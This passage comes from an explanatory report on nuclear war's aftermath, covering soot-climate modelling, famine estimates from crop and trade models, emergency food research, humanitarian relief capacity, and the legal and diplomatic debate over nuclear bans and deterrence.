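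For larger amounts of soot, the committee's estimates depend mainly on one set of WACCM simulations that Toon and colleagues published in 2019. The shortage of other simulations is a serious gap, because scaling earlier soot estimates to the committee's scenario for a US–Russian war gives roughly 6 to 36 Tg, which is more than 5 Tg but much less than 150 Tg.

A Canadian model gave very different results in this range. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated the release of 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia on 1 January. More than two thirds of the soot was gone within a year. From the sixth to the fifteenth year the world was only 0.2 to 0.6°C colder, a smaller cooling than Mills and colleagues found after ten years with 5 Tg. With 12 Tg, the world warmed by about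 0.4°C in the first summer because soot in the lower atmosphere sent extra heat to the ground.

The model in the Canadian study represents the stratosphere coarsely, has no stratospheric chemistry, and became unstable with more than about 40 Tg of soot. In a public review of the paper, Alan Robock asked for major revisions because the study did not explain the summer warming or why the soot disappeared so quickly. He also objected that the team had not used the soot amounts from the 2019 simulations, which would have allowed a direct comparison between the two models. Robock has a stake in the question, but a second, anonymous referee also doubted the explanation for the warming and noted that most of the soot amounts were simulated only three times.

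## Crop and trade models: how many people could starve

In the 1980s, scientists concluded that a large nuclear war would probably kill more people through hunger than through its explosions, and put the possible toll at one to four billion. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022) produced the main modern estimate. They calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after a war and how many people that food could support. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

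### From soot to harvests

Xia and colleagues modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and accepted the disputed assumption that burning cities would send that much into the stratosphere. For each amount, they used a climate model to estimate temperature, rainfall and sunlight in the following years. They used these results in a crop model to simulate maize, rice, soya beans and spring wheat in grid cells roughly 200 kilometres across. They assumed that winter wheat would lose the same share as spring wheat, and that all other crops would lose the average of the four. They also simulated the grass that grazing animals eat, and used a fishery model to estimate catches at sea.

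With 5 Tg of soot, simulated world crop production fell by an average of 7 percent in calories over the first five years. The loss reached 50 percent with 47 Tg, and about 90 percent in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Even a 7 percent drop would be larger than any since global records began in 1961. Crop losses were greatest at high northern latitudes, which include several of the main grain exporters. Fish catches fell less, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so extra fishing could not make up for the lost crops.

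### From harvests to people

Before turning harvests into meals, the team had to decide how people would behave:

- **Stores:** People eat all stored food in the first year, so the second year depends on new production.
- **Trade:** International food trade stops, and each country lives on what it produces.
- **Livestock:** In one version farmers keep feeding animals as before, and in another they give up livestock after the first year. The published death figures use a middle version, in which half of the animal feed that people could eat goes to people.
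- **Waste:** Households go on wasting about a fifth of their food, except in two extra runs for the largest war.

A country's food supply is the sum of its surviving food crops, the feed diverted to people, the fish catch, the remaining meat, milk and eggs, and a small amount from biofuel.

The last step divides this supply by 1,911 kilocalories per person per day. The team assumed that an underweight person could live and do normal work on that amount. The world average for the 37 Tg war shows how the calculation works:

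1. In 2010 the world had 2,855 kilocalories of food per person per day. After household waste of 20 percent, people ate about 2,284.
2. In the second year after the war, this falls by 28.1 percent, to about 1,642.
3. Dividing 1,642 by 1,911 gives 0.86, so the food could support 86 percent of the population.
4. The other 14 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the study is about 940 million.

Xia and colleagues' own figure for this war is 2.08 billion, more than twice as high, because they calculated each country separately and assumed no trade, so a surplus in one country cannot feed people in another. The food supply falls by 75 percent in China, 60 percent in the United States and 88 percent in Russia, but by only 5 percent in India, one of the countries at war. In France it rises by 16 percent, because people there eat grain that animals used to eat. If people in China normally ate about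 as much as the world average, roughly 900 million of them would be without food, over two fifths of the 2.08 billion.

The table gives the published results for all six amounts of soot. The last column repeats the world-average calculation, as if every country shared its food.

| Soot | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food, no trade | People without food if countries shared |
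|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | none |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | none |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion | about 0.1 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion | about 0.9 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion | about 1.6 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion | about 4.9 billion |

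Trade therefore matters most in the smaller wars. With 16 or 27 Tg, the world would still grow enough food for nearly everyone, and almost all of the hunger in the model occurs because food doesn't reach the countries that need it. With 150 Tg there is too little food anywhere, so sharing it would save fewer than one in ten of those who would otherwise starve. Eating all the food that households normally waste would save only about 260 million people in that war.

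The 5 Tg result is a poor measure of the effect of soot. Xia and colleagues also calculated that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, 94.8 percent of people could be fed. The remaining 5.2 percent is about 350 million people, more than the 255 million for the 5 Tg war. The war figure is lower because they assumed in that case that people would eat half of the animal feed.

### What the death figures mean

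The figures are the number of people the food supply could not support under these rules, not forecasts of deaths. The calculation gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to anyone else, which no government would do. If a country shared its food more evenly, more people would be underweight, and the number of deaths would depend on how long the shortage lasted. Of the versions without trade, the one in the table gives the lowest figures.

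The scenarios for India and Pakistan also assume severe wars. The 47 Tg war uses 500 warheads, more than the two countries have. The figure of more than 2 billion depends on at least 250 warheads of 100 kilotons exploding over cities. The 20 small city explosions in the National Academies committee's scenario would produce less soot than even the 5 Tg case. The committee's rough range of 6 to 36 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia corresponds in the table to between about 300 million and 2 billion people without food.

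Other simplifications make the estimates too high, because the team did not subtract people killed in the war from the number needing food, or let farmers switch crops or plant new land. The crop model makes the estimates too low by leaving out killing frosts, ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinators, and by assuming that irrigation water never runs short. The study also assumes that each country shares its food evenly among its regions. Deepak Ray, who reviewed the paper for the journal, pointed out in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* (2022) that national crop figures hide regional differences in which crops are grown and for what purposes.

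The estimates for more than 5 Tg come from a single run of one climate model, followed by one crop model and one fishery model. Xia and colleagues compared their crop model with six others for the 5 Tg war, and theirs gave a smaller loss than the average of the six.

### Other crop models, and ultraviolet light

Other crop models give similar losses. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Penn State University, simulated maize at 38,572 locations for the same six amounts of soot. Annual production fell by 7 percent with 5 Tg and by 80 percent with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) used a third model with six crops. In the worst year, harvested calories fell by 23 percent with 16 Tg, 53 percent with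 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg.

This agreement shows that crop models respond in much the same way to the same cold and darkness, but it gives less support to the climate figures used in them. Xia and Charles Bardeen, who ran the climate simulations for the 2022 study, also co-wrote the maize study.

The maize study also covers damage from ultraviolet light, which Xia and colleagues left out. This damage peaks six to eight years after the war and cuts production by up to a further 7 percent. *Simulating the unthinkable*, the university's press release by Mulhollem, adds this to the loss from cold to get a worst case of 87 percent. That probably overstates the loss in any single year, because the cold does most of its damage in the first few years, before the ultraviolet damage peaks.

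Planting varieties that ripen faster could raise production by 10 percent compared with no adaptation. If that means 10 percent of the reduced harvest, maize production in the worst year with 150 Tg would rise only from 20 to 22 percent of normal. Farmers would need the right seeds, which could be hard to find after a war, so the team proposes that governments store kits of seeds suited to each region in advance.

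Traditional local varieties, which farmers have bred over generations to suit local conditions, may not solve the problem either. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined such varieties of barley, maize, rice and sorghum in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*. After a nuclear war, most would be growing in a climate they are not adapted to.

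### Lost fertiliser, pesticides and fuel

Farming also depends on factories, refineries and power grids, which a nuclear war could destroy. Explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electrical grids over large areas without hitting any city. Mörsdorf (2021), in *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled*, estimated that if the world stopped making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields of maize, rice, soya beans and wheat would fall by 10 to 30 percent in the first year, while farmers still had some stocks. They would fall by 34 to 43 percent once the stocks ran out. Industrialised regions would lose the most, and Africa would lose less because its farmers use fewer of these inputs.

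Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues later published a version of this work as *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Jehn, a co-author, puts the largest losses at 70 percent in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

These losses would add to those from the cold. If cold alone left 47 percent of normal calories, as in the 47 Tg case above, losing 34 to 43 percent of the remainder would leave 27 to 31 percent of normal. The true combined loss would probably be somewhat smaller, because the regions that rely most on fertiliser and machinery are largely those where cold would already have ruined the harvest. The estimates also assume that industry stops worldwide, but a war might leave factories in many countries undamaged.

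Animals could replace some of the lost machinery. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) modelled the effects of 150 Tg of soot and a global collapse of industry, assuming that farmers would plough with draught animals. In this scenario, farmers could work more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. Eventually they would grow enough wheat to meet 80 percent of human calorie needs. But the working animals would eat a quarter of it, and without trade much of the rest would stay in countries that did not need it, so only 30 percent of needs would be met.

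### Emergency foods and continued trade

The main objection to Xia and colleagues' estimate is that it allows no trade and little adaptation. Much of the research on this comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to produce food after a catastrophe. Its researchers include Jehn and several people who wrote the crop studies above.

ALLFED's main study, *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), used Xia and colleagues' crop losses for the 150 Tg war. Its model calculated the best use of all available food, month by month, for ten years. The study reported the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

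With no trade and no adaptation, the food could support 15 percent of the world's population, close to the 19 percent that Xia and colleagues found under similar assumptions. The table shows how this share grows as measures are added to the model.

| Measures, each row adding to the one above | No food trade | Continued food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less food for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
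| Rationing of stores, and people fed before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

Of the roughly 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, the number without food falls from about 6.6 billion to 2.5 billion even without trade. Feeding those 2.5 billion requires both trade and emergency foods. Even the best case leaves little room for error, since today's food supply is about 116 percent of minimum needs in the same model.

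The emergency foods are:

- crops that tolerate cold, planted in the tropics
- seaweed
- crops in simple plastic greenhouses
- sugar made from wood and plant fibre in converted paper mills
- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas

None of these measures depends on a scientific breakthrough, but they would have to expand extraordinarily fast. Rivers and colleagues assume that greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, an area almost as large as Mexico. Seaweed farms would have to grow by 2,100 square kilometres a day and would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the production in 2016. As a precedent for rapid growth, Rivers and colleagues cite farms in the South China Sea that expanded from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 square kilometres) in 2011. The emergency plan would need to add 140 times that area every day.

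Rivers and colleagues are more cautious about moving crops. They assume that cold-tolerant crops would raise harvests in the coldest year from 11 to 17 percent of normal. The 2025 crop relocation study found that moving crops could double food production after 150 Tg of soot, but would not prevent widespread famine. Farmers could also clear shrubland and young forest. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario*, estimated that new cropland could supply 9 to 34 percent of the world's calorie needs in the first year.

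An adequate diet requires more than calories. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) examined whether emergency foods could provide balanced diets after a 150 Tg war. In his overview, Jehn describes the evidence as favourable but warns that poor countries could still face malnutrition without trade and a great deal of aid.

Rivers and colleagues describe their results as a best case. They estimate that expanding emergency food production as modelled would require $30 million to $300 million of research and trial plants before the war. Their model leaves out the collapse of banks and currencies, damage to power grids and ports, and any loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. It therefore shows that producing enough food might be physically possible, but not that people would manage to do it.

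### Whether countries would keep trading

Rivers and colleagues themselves expect most food trade to stop unless governments agree beforehand to keep it going. Several countries banned food exports during the rice price crisis of 2007–08, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even though the world's harvest was close to normal each time. If a few large exporters stopped selling after a nuclear war, others could quickly follow.

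Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, estimated how much food trade would remain even if no government banned it. They started with the 2022 trade in wheat, rice, maize and soya beans and reduced each country's exports in proportion to its crop losses from Xia and colleagues. With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their food imports. Removing the countries at war from the network made little further difference, because cold had already destroyed the harvests of the largest exporters. With 150 Tg, most countries lost almost all their imports.

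Trade losses would vary by crop. Most countries would lose only 30 to 50 percent of their rice imports, because India, the largest exporter, would stay fairly warm. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left, so a ban on its exports could effectively end the world's wheat trade.

These estimates are probably too low, since governments would likely feed their own people first. If a country that normally exports 30 percent of its wheat lost 30 percent of its harvest, it would need everything left to maintain its usual consumption. In the model, it would still export 70 percent of the normal amount.

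The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it does not let countries find new trading partners. The trade scenario of Rivers and colleagues instead pools all the world's food, including new crops in the tropics and surplus seaweed from countries with long coastlines. Those surpluses could give some governments a reason to keep selling. Countries might also send food early in exchange for a promise of supplies later. Neither study simulates how governments would bargain.

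Even if ships kept carrying food, many people might be unable to afford it. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, modelled cereal markets during a fall in harvests lasting several years. They found that prices could rise more than tenfold even as markets adjusted. They also found that accurate forecasts of how bad the shortage would become were critical to limiting the harm to people on low incomes.

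Rationing can protect the poor within a country. British rationing during the Second World War gave the poorest people a better diet than they had before the war, although imported meat may also have helped. No comparable system exists between countries. Jehn's overview concludes that there are no clear ideas for how to maintain trade and cooperation after a nuclear war, and that maintaining them is a bigger obstacle than any physical limit on food production. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review of the options, also treats maintaining trade as a top priority.

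### Crops grown in nuclear winter light

Until this year, nobody had checked the crop models by growing staple crops under the light and temperatures expected in a nuclear winter. In February, Jehn wrote that researchers at Penn State and ALLFED had started such trials but not finished them. The first results came out in May.

For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (2026), Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in chambers that reproduced an extreme nuclear winter. All three crops produced usable harvests in the tropical chamber, which was at 18 to 20°C with roughly a tenth of the light of a clear summer midday. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average. Canola and potato yields were about equal to their world averages, but the team had only one pot of each.

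In the chamber for temperate regions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, but the canola did not. The team could still gather 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes of wheat per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a control chamber with more light stayed upright, so the dim light was probably the cause.

The crop models do not include this kind of failure, so they may overestimate temperate cereal harvests. Including it would hardly change Xia and colleagues' estimate for northern countries after a 150 Tg war, because their model already puts the food supply of the United States and Russia about 99 percent below normal. It matters more for plans to grow hardy wheat in temperate regions that would still be warm enough for it. Canola may be a safer choice there, and the 2025 relocation study already favoured rapeseed for the most severe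 scenarios.

The tropical result supports the idea of moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, but it comes from six pots of wheat and one each of canola and potatoes. Plants in a chamber do not face frost, storms, pests or poor soil. Nobody has yet published similar trials of rice, maize or soya beans, three of the four crops used in Xia and colleagues' estimates. Nobody has yet grown any staple in a field under simulated nuclear winter conditions either.

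## Humanitarian assessments: whether help is possible and what states conclude

Food studies cover the years after a large nuclear war, while relief and health organisations have studied whether anyone could treat the wounded after even one nuclear explosion over a city. The main assessments agree that no country or agency could do this adequately, but governments disagree about what to conclude from this.

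### Hospital beds, burns and blood

In 1983 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed an expert committee's findings on nuclear war. According to that year's United Nations yearbook, the committee had concluded that nobody could systematically prepare health services for such a war. The revised report, WHO's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), gives the figures behind that conclusion.

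Its simplest case is a single 1-megaton air burst over Boston, a metropolitan area of about 2.8 million people. A US government agency had estimated 695,000 deaths and 735,000 injured survivors. If doctors were killed and injured at the same rate as everyone else, half of Boston's 5,186 doctors could still work, and each would have about 280 patients. A public health commissioner expected 80 percent of the doctors to be dead or injured, leaving about 700 patients for each of the rest. Most hospitals were in the target area, so 83 percent of the beds would be lost.

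| Attack | Patients | Beds | Patients per bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton bomb on Boston | 735,000 injured | 2,135 still usable | about 340 |
| Major attack on London | more than 1 million injured | about 7,500 still usable | more than 130 |
| 6,559 megatons on the United States | 2.12 million with critical burns | 1,400 burn beds, assuming no losses | about 1,500 |

Severe burns need weeks of intensive care. In good conditions, doctors can save people with third-degree burns on up to half of their skin. WHO's experts thought this limit could drop to a fifth after a nuclear attack, when many patients would also have wounds or radiation sickness.

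Radiation sickness is just as demanding to treat. In 1978 four people in France accidentally received very high doses, and each needed sterile conditions, large amounts of antibiotics and 50 to 100 transfusions of blood cells. Someone who receives 2 to 5 gray can survive with good care but would need 8 to 12 weeks in hospital. Early symptoms are similar after fatal and survivable doses, so medical teams could not easily tell whom to treat first.

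The Boston case uses a larger warhead than most in service today. A newer study by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, modelled one 100-kiloton air burst over each of ten large cities. According to the British news site Ekklesia, the study estimated hundreds of thousands to more than a million injured people per city, and dozens to hundreds of badly injured patients for each remaining bed. ICAN campaigns for a ban, but its results are similar to WHO's.

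If only one city were hit, hospitals elsewhere could help, but not enough. The United States has fewer than a million hospital beds, and patients already occupy most of them.

### Whether rescuers could get there

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has more direct experience of responding to a nuclear attack than any other relief body. Fritz Bilfinger, its first delegate to reach Hiroshima, cabled on 29 August 1945, more than three weeks after the bombing, that the city needed bandages, burn ointment and blood plasma. He estimated that over 100,000 wounded people were still in emergency hospitals.

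The ICRC's *Humanitarian Assistance in Response to the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) examines what would happen after even one fairly small explosion in or near a populated area. Debris would block the roads. Some places would be too radioactive to enter, or safe only for very short visits, even for rescuers willing to take the risk. Teams would need radiation detectors, protective equipment and a way to decontaminate patients before moving them.

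The danger to rescuers would depend on the height of the explosion. Fallout from a ground burst is most intense in the first hours, when the wounded most need help. After an air burst, radiation would not always keep rescuers out. The relief unit that entered Hiroshima the day after the air burst there received only small doses.

Foreign teams would also be hard to coordinate because they would have different mandates, safety rules and equipment, and would have to clear customs and find transport in a devastated region. The ICRC judged that running such an operation safely was "beyond any tested capability".

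*An Illusion of Safety* (2014), a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research with the UN's humanitarian and development agencies, examined the UN's own relief system. It found that relief organisations knew little about what a nuclear explosion would involve. The UN normally needs a request from the affected country before it can coordinate aid, and if that country's government had collapsed, other governments would have to agree on what to do. Aid would take time to arrive, and fear of another explosion could delay it further.

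ICRC specialists Loye and Coupland (2007) wrote in *Who will assist the victims of use of nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons* that it was uncertain who would help if a country needed international assistance. *International assistance for victims of use of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons* (Coupland and Loye, 2009) found no international plans that were both adequate and safe. The ICRC has since trained and equipped teams for at least small-scale emergencies, according to its framework paper *Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events*. National Red Cross societies have also asked their governments for response plans, and Lennane, an ICRC representative, writes that the answers varied in detail and usefulness.

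Preparation can still help even where an adequate response is impossible. UNIDIR recommended that the UN plan for "lower end" events, even if the help would be palliative. Advice to stay indoors could save more lives than doctors could. In the simulated attack on Chinese missile silos, shelter cut the average death toll by about three quarters.

WHO's experts were much more sceptical of shelters, partly because people in a burning city could suffocate in them. They also wrote that civil defence distracts from preventing nuclear war, which is a political judgement rather than a medical finding.

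### The World Court opinion of 1996

WHO's experts concluded that the only way to treat the health effects of nuclear war was to prevent the war, and they left the political steps toward prevention to others. But in 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The UN General Assembly sent the court its own question in 1994, as the Canadian Pugwash Group's *What did the World Health Organization say about nuclear weapons* recounts.

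In July 1996 the judges declined to answer WHO, because the legality of weapons was outside its responsibilities as a health agency. They did answer the General Assembly:

- No treaty or custom specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and none bans them completely.
- Any use must obey the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid unnecessary suffering.
- Threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to those laws, but the court could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.
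- States must negotiate on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

The judges split seven to seven on the third point, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven opposing judges voted against it because they thought every use was unlawful. Ten of the fourteen judges therefore considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. The advisory opinion does not bind any government.

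Britain and the United States had argued that a low-yield weapon could lawfully strike warships at sea or troops in a thinly populated area. The judges answered that no government had shown that such limited use would not escalate. Such use is still the hardest case for people who say no use can be lawful, since an explosion far out at sea might injure few civilians or none.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

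Norway brought the relief findings into diplomacy in 2013 by hosting a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Mexico and Austria held two more in 2014. The chair of each conference summarized the evidence, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the summaries.

| Conference | States present | The chair's conclusion about relief |
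|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | An adequate response is "unlikely", and it "might not be possible" to build the capacity for one |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | No state or organisation has the capacity, and none could build it |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | No adequate response is possible or ever likely to be, but preparation could reduce the harm, for example after a terrorist attack |

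Participants did not negotiate these summaries, so they record the hosts' conclusions and do not commit anyone else. The Nayarit summary is the most absolute, and the Vienna summary is closest to the ICRC and UNIDIR studies.

The Nayarit chair also wrote that radiation would increase hereditary disease, although studies of Japanese survivors' children have found no clear effect. Austria held another conference in 2022, which 80 states attended. Its chair concluded that even a limited regional war would probably cause a nuclear winter. The 2025 National Academies review does not support that much confidence.

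The political argument began in Nayarit, where the Mexican chair said that countries had eliminated other weapons after outlawing them, and called for a binding treaty. In Vienna, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" left by the lack of a comprehensive ban.

The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, stayed away from the Oslo and Nayarit conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna. The US delegation accepted the concerns about humanitarian harm and said they were why the United States was working to reduce its arsenal. But it opposed a ban, a convention or a fixed timetable, and argued that disarmament needed the right security conditions.

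In April 2015, Austria spoke for 159 states that wanted nuclear weapons never to be used again "under any circumstances". Two days later, Australia spoke for 26 states, most of them US allies, and argued that disarmament was possible only by working with nuclear-armed states. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan joined both statements.

### The ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member that did, voted against the treaty. On the same day, the United States, Britain and France said that a ban that ignored the security reasons for deterrence could not eliminate a single weapon.

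The treaty also requires its parties to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land. It entered into force in January 2021 and by late 2026 had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to a UN report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The ICRC urges every state to join in its *Frequently asked questions*.

### Two review conferences in 2026

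This spring's NPT review conference in New York ended without a final document, as the two before it had. In 2010 all the parties, including the five nuclear-armed ones, agreed to express "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. According to participants in the Pugwash workshop, a large majority at this year's conference wanted to keep such language, but the nuclear-armed parties opposed it.

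That account comes from a meeting of disarmament advocates and researchers, and does not give the five governments' positions separately. It also mentions several other disagreements, so the dispute over humanitarian language may not have blocked the document. But if these governments opposed words they had accepted in 2010, that would be a clear step backwards.

The TPNW's parties held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they call deterrence a "fallacy" that creates unacceptable risks and say nuclear weapons threaten every state's security. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they also urged all other states to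 join. Consensus was easier to reach than at the NPT conference because no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW.

Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, based her appeal on how medicine approaches conditions that have no cure (IPPNW (2026)).

The conference's most practical result was an agreement to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear testing, but it put off creating a trust fund to pay for this help. Diplomats had been considering the options for some time, and in June *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Khotcholava, 2026) had set out several ways to start one. Funding is difficult because none of the states that carried out the tests has joined the treaty. Unless outsiders contribute, the parties will have to pay for damage that other countries caused.

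### The UN scientific panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War to produce the first UN study of this kind since 1988. The panel may review existing research and commission new studies, including computer models, and must consult UN agencies, relief organisations and communities affected by nuclear weapons. It will cover fallout, which the National Academies committee had to leave out. The General Assembly is due to consider its report in 2027.

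The UN secretary-general appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025 from government nominations and a public call, according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The members do not represent their governments. Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, is the chair.

The membership makes it harder to dismiss the panel as one-sided. Manvendra Dubey works at Los Alamos, and Zhao Wuwen works at the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Masao Tomonaga is a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing and leads a local branch of the physicians' disarmament group. Sébastien Philippe, who simulated the attacks on missile silos, also advises the TPNW's parties. Georgiy Stenchikov ran one of the first nuclear winter simulations in Moscow in 1983 and now works in Saudi Arabia. No member is based at a Russian institution.

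When a General Assembly committee voted on the proposal in November 2024, 144 states, including China, supported it. Thirty abstained, including the United States, and France, Russia and Britain voted against. Britain argued that a panel would add little because the devastating consequences of nuclear war were already well known. The direct effects are well known, but the soot and its effect on the climate are not.

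Nordic governments also abstained on UN resolutions about the effects of nuclear war. According to Pugwash, they were worried that such initiatives could be used to challenge NATO's deterrence policy. This political concern suggests that these governments expect the findings to matter. Finland and Sweden had joined Austria's statement in 2015, before they became NATO members.

Members of the panel have begun presenting their work. At a meeting during the NPT conference in April, Cetto said that science could help identify practical steps for reducing the risk of war, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026). Participants in a consultation two days later asked for regular contact with outside experts and for indigenous and affected communities to have a voice (Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026)).

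### Two conclusions from the same evidence

The two sides mostly agree about what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, but disagree about whether the prospect of that harm deters governments from going to war.

Ban supporters argue that no use of nuclear weapons could be lawful or manageable, because no army could confine the effects to soldiers and no relief agency could treat the injured civilians. As long as the weapons exist, somebody may use them on purpose or by mistake. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African president of the TPNW conference, said the idea of keeping them forever without ever using them "defies credibility".

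Supporters of deterrence argue that the scale of the harm prevents war. A leader who expects millions of deaths in retaliation has an overwhelming reason not to attack, and a milder threat would deter less. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before 1945 and have not fought one since. On this view, giving up nuclear weapons could make large conventional wars more likely, and those have also killed tens of millions of people.

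Ban supporters reply that deterrence could work for eighty years and then fail once, harming countries that never chose to rely on it. The threat must also be believable, so governments must prepare to carry it out, which creates a risk of accidents and misjudgements. The chair of the 2022 Vienna conference said Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that nuclear weapons encourage their owners to start wars. India and Pakistan have also fought each other since both acquired nuclear weapons.

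The same wars can be cited as evidence that deterrence works. Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly over Ukraine, and India and Pakistan have kept their clashes limited. Defenders of deterrence also argue that after abolition, governments would still know how to build the weapons. In a crisis they could race to rebuild them, and the first to succeed would have an incentive to strike. Ban supporters can answer that rebuilding would take months or years, which would give diplomats far more time than a missile attack does.

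The second dispute is about whether a ban can work without the states that have the weapons. The evidence so far favours the sceptics, since no nuclear-armed state has joined and the number of usable warheads has grown every year since the treaty was adopted. Ban supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making the weapons less acceptable. The ICRC (2016) cites the example of poison gas, which states agreed in 1925 not to use in war and later banned altogether.

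But states kept making chemical weapons for decades after 1925. They destroyed the large stockpiles only under a later treaty that required inspections and included the United States and Russia. A ban can also lose support when countries feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the danger from Russia. Still, the landmine ban had restrained some countries that never joined it.

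The relief studies strongly support the claim that nobody could manage the aftermath of a nuclear attack on a city. They give less support to the claim that every possible use would be unlawful, because some targets are far from civilians. They cannot show whether deterrence works, which depends on how leaders behave in a crisis.

### Limiting arsenals by the harm to their owners

Some researchers accept deterrence but argue that it sets a maximum size for an arsenal as well as a minimum. If soot from an enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, using too many weapons would be self-destructive even if nobody fired back. Alan Robock and Brian Toon called this "self-assured destruction" in 2012.

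In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018), Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger tried to calculate how many warheads a country could use before the damage to its own society became unacceptable. They assumed the best case for the attacker, with no retaliation, and estimated how much food it would lose from the cooling its own attack caused. They concluded that the limit for any attacker was 100 warheads, and that 100 were enough to deter an enemy. In *Winter-safe deterrence* (2015), Seth Baum proposed a stricter limit of about 50 nuclear weapons for the whole world.

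Seven countries now have more than 100 usable warheads each. If those seven cut their stockpiles to 100 each, and Israel and North Korea kept what they have, the world's military stockpiles would fall from 9,745 warheads to 850.

These limits depend on the disputed soot estimates. If the Los Alamos simulations are right, 100 city fires would cool the climate very little, and the harm to the attacker would be too small to justify a limit of 100. If the Rutgers estimates are right, 100 warheads per country may be too many, because several countries could use theirs in the same war.

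Military planners would also object that a small arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, although submarines reduce that risk. China alone has more than 300 missile silos, so a country with 100 warheads could not attack them all. It would have to threaten cities instead, and burning cities produce the most soot.

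## Probability judgements: how likely nuclear war is and how it compares with other catastrophes

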